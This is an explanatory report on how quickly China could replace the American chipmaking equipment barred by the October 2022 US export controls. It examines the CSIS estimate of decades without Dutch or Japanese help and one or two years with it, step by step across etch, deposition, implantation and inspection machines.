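# How quickly China could replace American chipmaking equipment, with or without Dutch and Japanese suppliers

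## Which chipmaking machines the United States stopped selling to China

Chipmaking equipment, which official texts call semiconductor manufacturing equipment, is the machinery that turns thin discs of silicon, known as wafers, into computer chips. Companies from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands dominate the market for the advanced machines, and by 2022 China had become their largest customer. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department stopped American companies from selling Chinese chipmakers the machines for making advanced chips. The following year Gregory Allen and Emily Benson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. The paper estimated that China would need decades to replace the American machines on its own, but as little as a year or two with Dutch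 or Japanese help.

The United States stopped only some of its sales of chipmaking machines to China, and many Chinese buyers could still buy many of the machines. The sales it stopped did not include lithography scanners, the most complex machines in a chip factory, because American companies do not make them.

### From blank wafer to chip

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips on silicon wafers layer by layer, repeating a similar cycle of steps for most layers. A handful of companies sell most of the machines fabs use. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks ASML (Netherlands) first by revenue, with $27.5 billion, followed by Applied Materials (US), Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) and KLA (US).

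The cycle begins with deposition, in which a machine coats the wafer with a film of metal, insulator or silicon, sometimes only a few atoms thick. Applied Materials and Lam Research lead this market. They compete with Tokyo Electron and Kokusai of Japan and with ASM International of the Netherlands, which is a separate company from ASML.

Lithography then projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. First, a machine called a track spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, over the new film. The Japanese companies Tokyo Electron and Screen make nearly all the tracks that advanced fabs use. Next, a scanner shines light through a mask, a transparent plate that carries the pattern, and the track develops the photoresist much like a photograph. ASML is far ahead of the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon in scanners.

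Etching removes the film wherever the developed resist leaves it bare. For fine features, fabs use dry etching, which uses a plasma (an electrically charged gas) instead of a liquid. Lam Research and Applied Materials dominate sales of machines that etch conducting materials, while Tokyo Electron leads in machines that etch insulators. Cleaning machines then remove leftover resist and debris. Screen and Tokyo Electron sell most wet cleaning machines, and Lam Research has a smaller share.

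Ion implanters fire charged atoms into the silicon layers that hold a chip's transistors, its tiny switches, to change how the silicon conducts electricity. Applied Materials and a smaller American company, Axcelis, sell most implanters; Nissin and Sumitomo Heavy Industries make them in Japan. Polishing machines flatten the surface dozens of times during fabrication so that the next layer has a level base. Applied Materials is the largest supplier of these machines, and Ebara is the main Japanese one.

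The fab measures and inspects the wafer throughout production, which the industry calls process control. KLA specialises in it, and Hitachi High-Tech is one of its Japanese competitors. American companies hold most of the process control market, according to *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, a 2023 article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

The three countries divide the work unevenly, as the table shows. Most of the 2024 figures come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The figures for tracks and wet cleaning date from about 2021 and come from Ashley Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*. The implanter figure, which counts machines instead of revenue, deserves less trust because it comes from a commercial market report, MarketPublishers' *Global Ion Implantation Equipment for Semiconductors Market Growth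 2025-2031*.

| Step | United States | Netherlands | Japan | Year and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposition | 61% | 11% | 15% | 2024, CSET |
| Tracks for advanced lithography | – | – | 96% | c. 2021, Lin |
| Lithography | – | 79% | 17% | 2024, CSET |
| Dry etch | 59% | – | 29% | 2024, CSET |
| Wet etch and cleaning | 16% | – | 72% | c. 2021, Lin |
| Ion implantation | about 84% | – | – | 2024, MarketPublishers |
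| Polishing | 60% | – | – | 2024, CSET |

(Shares of worldwide sales; a dash means that the source gives no figure.)

Deposition covers several technologies, and a Japanese company may have some but not others. American companies had 86% of the 2024 market for physical vapour deposition, a common way of laying down metal films, according to CSET. In tube-shaped deposition furnaces, Lin gives the Japanese companies Kokusai and Tokyo Electron 84% of the market.

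To describe the equipment in Chinese fabs, which these figures don't cover, analysts use the localisation rate, the share of that equipment made by Chinese companies. They count it either by the value of new purchases or by the number of machines installed. Replacing a machine also takes time, because a fab tests any new machine before using it in volume production. This testing, called qualification, is needed because a fault at one step can ruin the work of all the earlier ones.

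### Nodes and the limits of light

Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing technology a node and label it with a length, such as 28 nm or 7 nm (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). Smaller numbers indicate more advanced technology, but they are not the spacing of the wires on the chip. According to SemiAnalysis, Taiwan's TSMC, the leading maker of chips for other firms, places the closest metal lines 64 nm apart in its 16 nm process and 40 nm apart in its 7 nm process.

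What a scanner can print in one exposure follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

Here CD is the width of the smallest feature, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the lens can collect. The factor k₁ depends on the rest of the process and cannot fall below 0.25. Immersion DUV lithography, which shines deep ultraviolet light through a layer of water, uses a wavelength of 193 nm and an NA of 1.35. At the minimum k₁, the narrowest line is about 36 nm wide, as is the gap beside it. A single exposure therefore cannot print lines closer than about 71 nm from center to center, and even TSMC's 16 nm process needs tighter spacing.

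Chipmakers get past this limit with multipatterning, which means exposing one layer several times to print finer features than a single exposure allows. Some versions replace the extra exposures with extra rounds of deposition and etch, so a fab that uses them relies more on deposition and etch machines, the kinds in which American companies are strongest. Both TSMC and China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, reached 7 nm with immersion scanners and multipatterning.

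Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) uses light of a far shorter wavelength than immersion deep ultraviolet lithography (DUV). Only ASML makes EUV scanners commercially, and it has never delivered one to China, so immersion DUV scanners are the most advanced that Chinese fabs have been able to buy. The less advanced types are, in descending order, "dry" argon fluoride scanners, which use the same 193 nm light as immersion scanners but without the water; krypton fluoride scanners, which use 248 nm light; and i-line machines, a technology already widespread by the mid-1980s.

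### The October 2022 rules

Washington had until then interfered little in this trade. Andre Barbe and Will Hunt of CSET, in a 2022 brief, noted that American companies applied for only seven licences to export chipmaking equipment to China in 2018, and that the government approved all seven. The change came on 7 October 2022 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau is the Commerce Department office that regulates exports. It drew the line between ordinary and advanced chips at three thresholds:

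- logic chips, which process data, at the 16 nm or 14 nm node or below, or with any transistor design that is not flat;
- DRAM, a computer's short-term memory, at 18 nm or below;
- NAND, its long-term storage, with 128 layers or more.

The strictest control applies to a new list of 11 types of machine. According to CSIS, only makers of advanced chips need these machines, and no foreign substitutes existed. All 11 are deposition machines, most of them for the tiny metal plugs and wires that connect transistors. The narrower the hole for a plug, the harder it is to fill with metal without leaving a gap. One entry covers machines that can fill a hole with tungsten or cobalt, leaving no gaps, when the hole is less than 40 nm wide and more than five times as deep as it is wide.

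An American company needs a licence to sell a listed machine to anyone in China. The bureau applies a "presumption of denial" to sales to Chinese-owned buyers, which CSIS calls a ban in practice. It considers applications case by case when the buyer is headquartered in the United States or one of a group of trusted countries. Shortly after the rules came out, the Commerce Department gave Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers one-year authorisations to keep equipping their advanced fabs in China.

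Etchers, implanters, polishers, inspection machines and most deposition machines fall outside the 11, in a much longer list of general-purpose equipment that fabs use for both old and new chips (CSIS calls it "node-agnostic"). The bureau restricted only certain uses of this equipment. A seller may not ship any item under US export jurisdiction to a Chinese fab that the seller knows makes advanced chips. If the seller does not know what a fab makes, it still needs a licence to ship chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technology there.

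Another provision directly affects how fast China could build replacements. It requires a licence for any item that the seller knows will be used to develop or produce chipmaking equipment in China, and the bureau again reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Chinese toolmakers therefore lost access to American components as well as to the finished machines they might have studied or competed with.

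The other provision requires "US persons", who include American citizens, permanent residents and companies, to get a licence to ship, help ship or service equipment for Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. This applies even to foreign-made equipment outside US jurisdiction. The provision mattered because American toolmakers build a lot of equipment abroad. Barbe and Hunt reported that Applied Materials did about half of its manufacturing in Singapore. The three largest American toolmakers had also told investors that they could, if necessary, supply blacklisted Chinese chipmakers from their overseas factories.

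### Who could still buy what

In 2022, some of SMIC's fabs mass-produced 14 nm logic chips, while many others worked at older nodes such as 28 nm and 55 nm. The 14 nm fabs lost access to all American equipment, including ordinary etchers and inspection machines as well as the 11 listed types. The 28 nm fabs lost only the listed machines, which they had little use for anyway, and could still buy general-purpose equipment.

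American suppliers had already needed licences to sell to SMIC since 2020, when the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. But as Barbe and Hunt explain, the policy of denial under that listing covered only items "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below, so the department could still approve most equipment for a 28 nm fab.

US export rules distinguished between SMIC's fabs for older chips and its fabs for newer ones, but general-purpose machines work in both, and SMIC has an obvious reason to move them. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2023 that SMIC already had over a hundred deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which it could reassign from older chips to newer ones. The rules limited what American companies could knowingly add to an advanced fab, but did not remove machines already in China.

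Dutch and Japanese companies together had more than 99% of the world market for scanners and the simpler steppers in 2019, so there were almost no American sales for a U.S. ban to stop. The Dutch government had already stopped licensing EUV exports to China in 2019. Immersion scanners were still available, and ASML said after October 2022 that it "can continue to ship all non-EUV lithography systems to China".

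Washington could reach foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims control over goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote new versions of the rule for advanced computing chips, for supercomputers and for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. Washington chose to negotiate over the Dutch and Japanese toolmakers rather than use the rule against them.

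Those negotiations aimed partly to prevent backfilling, in which a supplier in another country sells what American suppliers may no longer sell. For example, Tokyo Electron might win an etch order that Lam Research had to turn down. American toolmakers had complained of this risk, naming Tokyo Electron and ASM International as the likely winners. The negotiations also aimed to restrict advanced scanners, which no American company sold. An estimate of how soon China could replace the machines that Applied Materials and Lam Research stopped selling therefore doesn't cover how soon it could do without ASML.

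## Where the estimates of one to two years and of decades come from

Both estimates come from one sentence in the 2023 CSIS paper. Allen and Benson judged that China on its own would "likely" have needed decades to replace the machines that American companies could no longer sell it, but that with Dutch or Japanese help it could have been "back up and running in as little as a year or two". They did not specify which machines they meant. Their wording covers the 11 listed types of deposition machine and the general-purpose American equipment that advanced Chinese fabs could no longer buy, but not lithography scanners, which American companies no longer made.

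Allen and Benson cited no source for either estimate and gave no range or model. They had interviewed people for other parts of the paper, including some who knew what the January 2023 agreement between the three governments covered, but they cited no interview for either estimate. The only reason they gave for the shorter one was that Dutch and Japanese companies had "advanced technological capabilities in highly related disciplines".

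The sentence compares a typical case with a best case, since decades is the "likely" time for China alone and "as little as" a year or two is the shortest time with help. Allen and Benson gave neither the likely time with help nor the shortest time without it. If those were, say, five years and ten, the sentence would still be true, but the gap would look much smaller. The longer figure is also the time needed to replace machines, while the shorter one is the time until China is running again, which might happen at a fab before every machine has a replacement.

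The sentence also describes something that Allen and Benson thought would not happen. They were explaining what would have happened if the United States had acted alone: American companies would have lost revenue, their foreign rivals would have grown stronger, and China's military technology would hardly have suffered. "But that is not going to happen," they wrote, because the Netherlands and Japan had agreed in late January 2023 to join the controls. Some officials preferred to call the result an "understanding", since details remained open, but people with knowledge of it told CSIS that it included a promise to prevent backfilling. The contrast between the two figures showed why that promise mattered. It was not a forecast for the years after the agreement. The danger may not have passed as completely as Allen and Benson thought, since a later CSIS report, *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor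 Export Controls*, still describes the American restrictions on toolmakers as "uniquely broad and unilateral".

### What "decades" takes for granted

Allen and Benson did not list their assumptions, but the text around the sentence makes most of them fairly clear. They called China's equipment industry "tiny", which was accurate by sales. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), an assessment for CSET, put the Chinese share of the world market for fab equipment at 1% in 2019, against 44% for the United States, 29% for Japan and 23% for Europe. *Export controls effectively constrain China's advance in microchip production*, a 2023 brief from the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS), put the Chinese share at less than 3% in 2021.

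Chinese toolmakers' small share of past sales is weak evidence of how quickly they could replace foreign equipment, particularly if nobody had been trying very hard. Khan calculated in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021) that 65% of an initial $12.7 billion in Chinese chip subsidies went to fabs, 17% to chip designers, and 8% to equipment and materials together. According to DIIS, toolmakers began to receive significant sums only with the second round of the "Big Fund", the national chip investment fund that China set up in 2014 and renewed in 2019.

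However, several observers doubted that more money would speed up progress much. CSET, in its 2021 study of China's progress in chipmaking equipment, judged that the available funding probably exceeded what the young industry could use efficiently. A US official made the same point about chip subsidies in general to CSIS for its 2023 report, *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*. The report itself concluded that more than a decade of intense Chinese work on equipment had produced relatively little.

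The estimate also depends heavily on the words "by itself", because three of the five things that CSET said could speed up Chinese toolmakers come from outside China: foreign components, copying (by taking machines apart or stealing designs), and engineers with experience abroad. The other two are subsidies and fabs willing to test unfinished machines. CSET found that about 1,100 Chinese nationals were working for foreign toolmakers at the time, and that the few who returned often took top jobs.

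Export controls can reduce such help but can hardly end it. In a late 2023 interview with The Wire China, an online magazine, Allen said that Chinese toolmakers readily made "millimeter for millimeter" copies of American and Japanese machines. He said they also looked up the foreign companies that supplied parts to American toolmakers and tried to buy from them directly. Some suppliers could not sell to them, including the German optics company Zeiss, which Allen understood to have an exclusive arrangement with ASML, but others had no such contract. Even without Dutch and Japanese machines, China could therefore still have bought German or South Korean parts, and Allen and Benson urged Germany and South Korea to join the controls.

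The strongest argument for a long delay is that a fab needs many different machines. Before October 2022, as CSIS explained, a Chinese company could improve its etchers while its customers imported everything else. When the United States, the Netherlands and Japan all restrict exports, a single good Chinese machine is nearly useless, because only a complete set can produce a finished chip. The fab therefore has to wait for the slowest replacement. If three necessary machines take 5, 8 and 20 years to develop, the wait is 20 years, or 8 if a foreign supplier provides only the hardest one. CSIS also cited the large gap between a working prototype and a machine that performs reliably at scale, and the near-total ban on advice from American, Dutch and Japanese experts.

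How long China needs also depends on whether it has to match a fixed set of machines, such as those of 2022, or catch up with foreign toolmakers, which keep improving their products. The second task is much larger. Suppose a company is L years behind and develops its machines r times as fast as its rivals. It matches today's foreign machines after L / r years, but it catches up with its rivals only after L / (r − 1) years. A company that is ten years behind and works a quarter faster needs 8 years for the first and 40 for the second, so the same facts can support an estimate of years or of decades.

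Allen and Benson wrote about replacing the equipment that the United States had stopped selling, which is the smaller task. The target was also fixed, since according to CSIS the Biden administration meant to hold the 2022 performance thresholds constant instead of raising them every few years. A Chinese fab would have met those thresholds with machines that the rest of the world regarded as old.

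Allen's later remarks suggest a shorter time for some of these machines. Asked by The Wire China what China could make on its own, he cited a claim by AMEC, a large Chinese toolmaker, that it would have machines for all the deposition and etching needed to make memory chips close to the October 2022 thresholds. "That is years away, but not decades away," Allen said. His longest estimate, "a decade away or more", was for EUV lithography, which the original sentence did not cover. His remark about AMEC relies on the company's own claim, covers only memory chips, allows for foreign parts and leaves out inspection machines. Still, deposition and etch are two of the three kinds of equipment that Allen and Benson had given as examples of American dominance.

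### What "a year or two" takes for granted

The estimate of one to two years holds only if Dutch or Japanese companies can make the missing machines, want to, and are allowed to. It is reasonable to think they could make much of the general-purpose equipment, since Tokyo Electron and ASM International already competed with American companies in deposition, and Tokyo Electron also did so in etching. In a note published on the chip industry website SemiWiki just after the January 2023 agreement, the investment adviser Semiconductor Advisors expected the wider controls to hurt every equipment company. The one advantage it saw for Applied Materials and Lam Research was that they no longer had to fear losing their Chinese business to Japanese or Dutch rivals such as Tokyo Electron and ASM International.

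Allen and Benson's own evidence casts doubt on their estimate for the 11 listed types. They wrote that these had no foreign substitutes, and that some were among the most complicated and precise machines in the world. They put the cost of developing rival products, across the categories that American companies dominated, at "billions or tens of billions of dollars". The whole semiconductor industry spent $64.6 billion on research and development in 2018, according to Khan and colleagues. Spending $20 billion within two years would have taken about 15% of that sum each year. A large toolmaker could have afforded the bottom of the range, $2 billion over two years. But it would also have had to design, build and test a new machine in that time, and its Chinese customer would have had to qualify it.

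Dutch and Japanese toolmakers had increasingly avoided head-to-head competition in these categories, Allen and Benson explained, because they could expect only a small and unprofitable share of the market. The American ban would have let them sell in China without American competitors, and profits there could have helped them challenge American companies elsewhere. China accounted for 26% of world demand for chipmaking equipment in 2021, by CSIS's figures. But the opportunity might not have lasted. According to the same CSIS report, the Chinese government regarded imported equipment as a stage on the way to self-sufficiency, so a Japanese company would have been investing billions to supply a customer that planned to do without it. Washington could also have let American companies sell there again at any time.

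Finally, the Dutch and Japanese governments would have had to allow the sales, and Washington would have had to tolerate them. Washington chose not to apply the foreign direct product rule to these companies in 2022, but it could have reversed that decision. Allen told The Wire China that when the Commerce Department revised its rules in October 2023, it included a new standard for American content that effectively blocked Dutch sales of immersion scanners. If backfilling had begun to succeed, Washington would have had a strong reason to do the same for deposition and etch equipment.

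The passage is consistent with the rest of the paper only if the estimate of one to two years is limited to cases where a Japanese or Dutch company already sold a suitable machine. A fab has to wait for the slowest replacement, so one missing machine would have made the estimate too short for a fab that could not work around it.

### Three meanings of "back up and running"

The plausibility of each estimate depends on what China is trying to recover. The most modest goal is to keep existing advanced lines working. Fabs lost access to American spare parts and engineers in October 2022, and DIIS noted that advanced equipment typically needs servicing at least every six months. Officials in Washington expected SMIC to shut down or drastically shrink its advanced production. Instead, as Allen told The Wire China, SMIC kept its fab running and improved its technology. This was partly because South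 Korea was an important source of spare parts. For this goal, one to two years is, if anything, too long, and an estimate of decades makes little sense because a fab that cannot find parts closes long before then.

A fab that wants to expand faces a harder problem, because it needs complete sets of new machines. In the same interview, Allen said the tighter rules on immersion scanners would not close SMIC's existing 7 nm line but would make it harder to double or triple its output, or raise it tenfold. With Dutch and Japanese help, a year or two is a plausible minimum for replacing American machines at steps where those suppliers already had one to sell. Without that help, replacement would take from a few years for ordinary etchers and cleaning machines to perhaps decades for the most difficult equipment.

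The hardest recovery to achieve is advanced production at a competitive cost. DIIS argued that the controls should be judged by this standard. It said China could make chips with only Chinese equipment, but very inefficiently, and that the United States aimed to raise the cost of advanced chips rather than prevent them entirely. The estimate of decades fits this standard best, because China would have to match the costs of foreign rivals who keep improving.

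"A year or two" does not fit China at all, since it had no such position to regain. In 2021, when Chinese fabs could still buy most American equipment, Khan counted only a small amount of 14 nm production, three generations and six years behind the best in the world. SMIC's early 7 nm process relied on multipatterning, and DIIS described the yield of such a process (the share of chips that work) as very low. Substitutes for American deposition and etch machines could have restored that situation but not improved it much.

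### Other estimates from 2021 to 2023

Estimates of decades had appeared before Allen and Benson's. In early February 2023, the week after the three governments reached their agreement, the *South China Morning Post* published Liu's article *Why Chinese AI and semiconductors could fall decades behind*. It reported an industry consultant's view that China would need at least 20 years to regain lost ground without foreign technology. That estimate assumes that China has lost Dutch and Japanese equipment as well as American. The SemiWiki note, published around the same time, predicted that copying American, Japanese and Dutch machines would "take decades".

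The reasons in that note are more informative than the number. Semiconductor Advisors pointed to the lenses that Zeiss and Nikon make for scanners, and to the millions of lines of code that KLA's machines use to analyse defects. It conceded that China might manage to copy some deposition and etch machines. Its case for decades was therefore strongest for lithography and inspection. American companies dominate inspection but sell no scanners. Deposition and etch machines, for which the case was weakest, made up much of the lost American trade.

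In a survey by the Swiss bank UBS, which DIIS reported in 2023, 97% of respondents expected Chinese companies to achieve a market breakthrough in non-critical equipment, but only 3% expected one in critical equipment within three years. Seventy percent rated Chinese machines worse than foreign ones for stability, precision and reliability. These answers are evidence against a quick recovery by China alone, but they don't show whether the delay would be five years or thirty, because the question covered only the next three years.

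In 2021, CSET had already asked seven specialists when China would have an internationally competitive photolithography industry, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Replacing American machines is a different question, because this one concerned lithography and because a fab can use a machine that would never sell abroad. The AI Futures Project also considered the wording vague. The survey is more useful on causes. The experts rated skilled people as China's most important bottleneck in equipment, about as important as investment, access to blueprints and access to inspection machines combined. If they were right, a few experienced Japanese engineers might have helped a Chinese toolmaker more than another subsidy.

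Other early figures measure how many years China was behind, not how long it would take to catch up. *China Chips*, a 2021 analysis by the business research firm EqualOcean, put the gap at four years for cleaning machines and five for diffusion equipment, which heats wafers in furnaces. For cleaning, the firm noted that the best Chinese machine suited a 14 nm production line while Tokyo Electron's suited 5 nm and 7 nm, and it converted that difference into years using the history of Japanese development. A Chinese company could make the same progress faster than Japanese companies did, because it knows which designs worked, or more slowly, because it lacks the customers and suppliers they had.

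CSET's tool-by-tool assessment shows that some types of equipment would be harder for China to replace than others, though it gives no dates. Khan and colleagues rated China's capability in each type of equipment on a four-step scale, from internationally competitive to minimal or none, mostly with data from 2019. They found moderate and growing strength in polishing machines and in some etching and cleaning machines. They placed scanners, process control, advanced deposition and some ion implanters among China's greatest weaknesses. The strictest American controls, on the 11 types of deposition machine, therefore fell on an area where China had very little capability.

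## How a Dutch or Japanese company would replace an American machine

A Chinese fab that loses its American supplier could realistically replace a machine in a year or two if a Dutch or Japanese company already sells one for the same step. In that time, the fab has to try out the new machine, write a recipe for it, qualify it and wait for the supplier to build enough copies. If no company sells a suitable machine, a supplier has to develop one first, so five years is a better guess.

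### From design to volume production

Development usually takes longest, and outsiders seldom learn when it began. One of the better-documented cases is an etcher for NAND memory, which stacks memory cells in hundreds of layers. The etcher has to drill a narrow "channel hole" through the whole stack. Lam Research had 100% of the market for this step, according to Yole Group's *Tokyo Electron takes aim at NAND etching leader Lam Research*. Tokyo Electron announced a rival process in June 2023. TechPowerUp's *Tokyo Electron Develops Memory Channel Hole Etching for 400+ Layer 3D NAND* (2023) reports that it works at very low temperatures and cuts a hole 10 micrometres deep in 33 minutes, enough for more than 400 layers. Toshiki Kawai, Tokyo Electron's chief executive, expected chipmakers to adopt it in two to three years. Tokyo Electron was an experienced etcher maker that already had a working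 process, so his forecast leaves out the research that came before.

The customer then evaluates the machine, and toolmakers often put it in the customer's fab before the customer has agreed to buy it. ACM Research, a US-listed company that makes cleaning machines mostly in Shanghai, calls such machines "first tools". It delivered more than 1,435 machines between 2009 and the end of 2025, and at that point customers had not yet accepted or decided to buy roughly one in eight of them. The American implanter maker Axcelis had four evaluation machines at customers' sites, according to its *Form 10-K* for 2025. Its machines sell for $2.6 million to $12 million each, so a trial ties up a lot of the supplier's money.

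A chipmaker can start testing a new machine sooner by sending wafers to the supplier. The South Korean memory maker SK hynix tested Tokyo Electron's new etcher by shipping wafers to laboratories in Japan instead of installing a machine at home, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chipmaking to go subzero*. Axcelis runs a similar laboratory in Massachusetts, where customers can test their own process steps under conditions close to those in their fabs.

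Tuning the recipe means finding the gas flows, pressure, temperature, power and time that give the result the fab wants. An American recipe will not work unchanged in a Japanese machine, because the two chambers differ in shape and in how they feed gas and power to the wafer. The engineers also have to make the new step work with the steps before and after it. For example, a hole with slightly different walls may need a different film inside it. A device such as a microprocessor takes more than 300 steps on over 50 types of machine, by Axcelis' count. Dutch and Japanese companies have an advantage over American ones in this work because they can still keep engineers inside Chinese fabs, as CSIS pointed out in 2024.

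The fab then qualifies the machine by running enough wafers through it to see whether it holds its settings and whether the chips work. ACM Research told investors that a chipmaker typically keeps a qualified supplier for "the specific production application and process node", so an etcher that SMIC has qualified for one layer at 28 nm still has to be qualified for another layer, or for 14 nm, though the engineers will know the machine by then. A fab that had already qualified a second supplier for the same step before it lost the American one can skip everything up to this point and order more machines from the second supplier.

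Finally, the supplier has to build the machines. ACM Research needs up to six months to make one to a customer's specifications. To save time, it sometimes starts work based on a customer's non-binding forecast, and may then be left with a machine that nobody buys.

### Two cases in numbers

The table compares a rival product already on sale with one that a company still has to develop. Its durations are illustrative assumptions, except for the six months to build a machine, which is ACM Research's upper limit.

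| Stage (months) | Product already on sale | Product to be developed |
|---|---|---|
| Design and prototype | 0 | 30 |
| Build an evaluation machine | 6 | 6 |
| Tune the recipe | 3 | 9 |
| Qualify the machine | 6 | 12 |
| Build the production machines | 6 | 6 |
| Total, one stage after another | 21 | 63 |
| Total with overlaps | 12 | 51 |

The fab can overlap stages by sending test wafers to the supplier's laboratory while the supplier builds the evaluation machine, and by ordering production machines before qualification ends. Ordering early is risky, because if the machine fails qualification, the fab is left with expensive machines it cannot use.

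For the existing product, the total is between one year and just under two, very close to Allen and Benson's "a year or two". For the new product, it is between four and a quarter and five and a quarter years. The assumed durations after the prototype look about right, since they add up to 21 to 33 months and Kawai expected two to three years. Even with both shortcuts, the company would have to design the new machine in three months to finish within two years, so in practice it must already have had a prototype before the American ban.

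A fab under pressure could shorten qualification by accepting lower yields, but it usually needs several replacements at once. If five different machines each have an independent 80% chance of being ready within two years, the chance that all five are ready by then is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. An estimate of one to two years can therefore be fair for each machine but too short for the whole production line.

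### Etch, deposition and polishing

Market shares give a first idea of which rivals are ready. Only suppliers that are neither American nor Chinese can backfill, so the third column of the next table gives their combined market share. In most rows, this is what remains after subtracting the American and Chinese shares. CSET warns that market shares lag behind innovation and do not show what a particular company can make.

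| Machine | American suppliers | Neither American nor Chinese | Year and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry etch | 59% | 30% | 2024, CSET |
| Channel-hole etch for NAND | 100% | 0% | c. 2023, Yole Group |
| Atomic layer deposition | under 50% | over 50% | c. 2024, CSIS |
| Chemical vapour deposition | 78% | 15% | 2024, CSET |
| Physical vapour deposition | 86% | under 4% | 2024, CSET |
| Polishing | 60% | about 30% | 2024, CSET |
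| Ion implantation (machines) | about 84% | at most 16% | 2024, MarketPublishers |

Most of the gap in etching could close within one to two years. In the SemiAnalysis article *Caught in the Crossfire*, Patel and Ahmad (2023) expected that if Washington restricted Lam's etchers, Chinese fabs would "rapidly" replace them with Tokyo Electron's. They added that many kinds of US regulation would not apply to Tokyo Electron, because it designs and builds its tools mainly in Japan. The switch would be easiest for etching insulators, where Tokyo Electron already leads, and would take more work for conductors.

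Channel holes were the exception in 2023, when a Chinese NAND maker would have had to wait for Tokyo Electron to finish its new machine. Kawai's two to three years have since passed, so the wait should now be much shorter. SemiAnalysis thought a lot of market share could shift from Lam to Tokyo Electron, but Chiang and Hsiao reported in *Lam Research ramps up ultra-low temperature etching* that Lam's own low-temperature etcher, Cryo 3.0, had reached stable mass production. Lam's progress matters a lot to chipmakers that can buy from either company. A Chinese fab that cannot buy from Lam only needs a machine good enough for the chips it wants to make, and the American threshold for NAND is just 128 layers.

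How easily a Dutch or Japanese company could replace an American deposition machine depends heavily on the technology. In atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film one layer of atoms at a time, the Dutch company ASM International has more than half the market, according to investor materials that CSIS cites. SemiAnalysis estimates that Japan's Kokusai has about 70% of the market for batch machines, which coat many wafers at once, and that Tokyo Electron has most of the rest. A fab that already uses these suppliers would have little to replace. Epitaxy, which grows a nearly perfect crystal on the wafer, is also a good candidate for a quick switch. Patel and Ahmad thought ASM International could win "massive" market share in China if Washington restricted American sales of either technology.

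Chemical vapour deposition machines, which form a film from reacting gases, are harder to replace. Suppliers outside the United States and China have only 15% of sales, spread over many different films. A Japanese company might have a good machine for a common insulating film, which could plausibly replace the American one in one to two years. The same company might have no machine for tungsten plugs, and replacing that American machine would take much longer.

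Physical vapour deposition looks even worse. Japanese companies lost four percentage points of this market between 2019 and 2024, and suppliers outside the United States and China now hold less than 4% of it by value. A buyer who wanted a Japanese machine for metal films would often need a company to develop a new one or revive a product line it had let shrink. Most of the 11 types of machine on the October 2022 list lay down metal plugs and wires, so the machines under the strictest American rules would also be the slowest to replace.

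Polishing machines are the easiest of these categories to replace. CSET considers them less complex than other fab equipment, and Ebara already sells them. Chinese companies' share of the world market for these machines rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, which shows how quickly fabs can change suppliers when a working machine exists. Ebara could probably take over most of Applied Materials' polishing machine sales to advanced Chinese fabs within one to two years.

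### Ion implantation and process control

Implanters come in three main kinds. High-current machines put many atoms close to the surface, high-energy machines drive fewer atoms deep into the wafer, and medium-current machines cover the range in between. Axcelis says that only it and Applied Materials sell a full range. It names Sumitomo Heavy Industries and Nissin in Japan and Advanced Ion Beam Technology in Taiwan as companies Chinese customers might switch to. Without American machines, a Chinese fab could therefore still buy some of its implanters abroad, but it would have to combine machines from several makers.

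These makers are small. In 2023 Patel and Ahmad described an unnamed type of machine for which two American companies had about 95% of the market. The description fits implantation, because one of the two companies was mid-sized and earned over 95% of its revenue from this type, and Axcelis earned 98% of its revenue from implantation in 2025. Whether the American share is 84% or 95%, a few Japanese implanters could reach a Chinese fab within two years. Replacing American supply across China would take longer, because the rivals would first have to grow.

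Process control consists of small markets, and one or two companies often dominate each. Hitachi High-Tech makes electron microscopes that measure the width of lines on the wafer. ASML sells machines that check whether one layer lies exactly on top of the last. A fab could qualify such products within one to two years. Lasertec specialises in inspecting masks, but its best-known machines are for EUV masks, so a fab without EUV scanners does not need them.

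KLA's main strength is optical inspection, in which a machine scans patterned wafers with light and software picks out the defects that matter. Electron beams can find smaller defects but scan wafers far too slowly to replace optical inspection on a production line. Applied Materials announced in December 2022 that it had over half the market for electron-beam systems. KLA still dominated inspection and measurement as a whole, however, and gained share again in 2025, according to Castellano's *Applied Materials Lost Share Across Key Semiconductor Equipment Markets in 2025* (2026). No Dutch or Japanese company matches KLA's range of optical machines, so closing this gap would probably take at least as long as the new product in the illustration. In 2024, CSIS similarly named advanced measurement machines, along with lithography, as equipment that export controls can more easily deny to China.

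### Whether the sale is worth making

A company that already has a suitable machine has little to lose by selling it in China, as long as its government allows the sale, but a company that has to develop one needs to earn back the cost. Allen and Benson's estimate of "billions or tens of billions of dollars" covered several categories, and a single category costs less. Axcelis, which makes almost nothing but implanters, spent $311 million on research and development from 2023 to 2025.

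Suppose a Japanese company spends $300 million to develop a missing machine, sells it for $5 million and keeps 45% of the price after production costs, about Axcelis' gross margin in 2025. It would need to sell about 133 machines to recover the development cost. Axcelis' revenue from new machines in 2025 was $571 million, equivalent to about 114 machines at that price. The Japanese company would have to sell more than an established maker sells worldwide in a year, mostly to Chinese customers, and could not start until the machine was ready some five years later. The project makes sense only if the company expects American rivals to stay locked out for perhaps seven or eight years.

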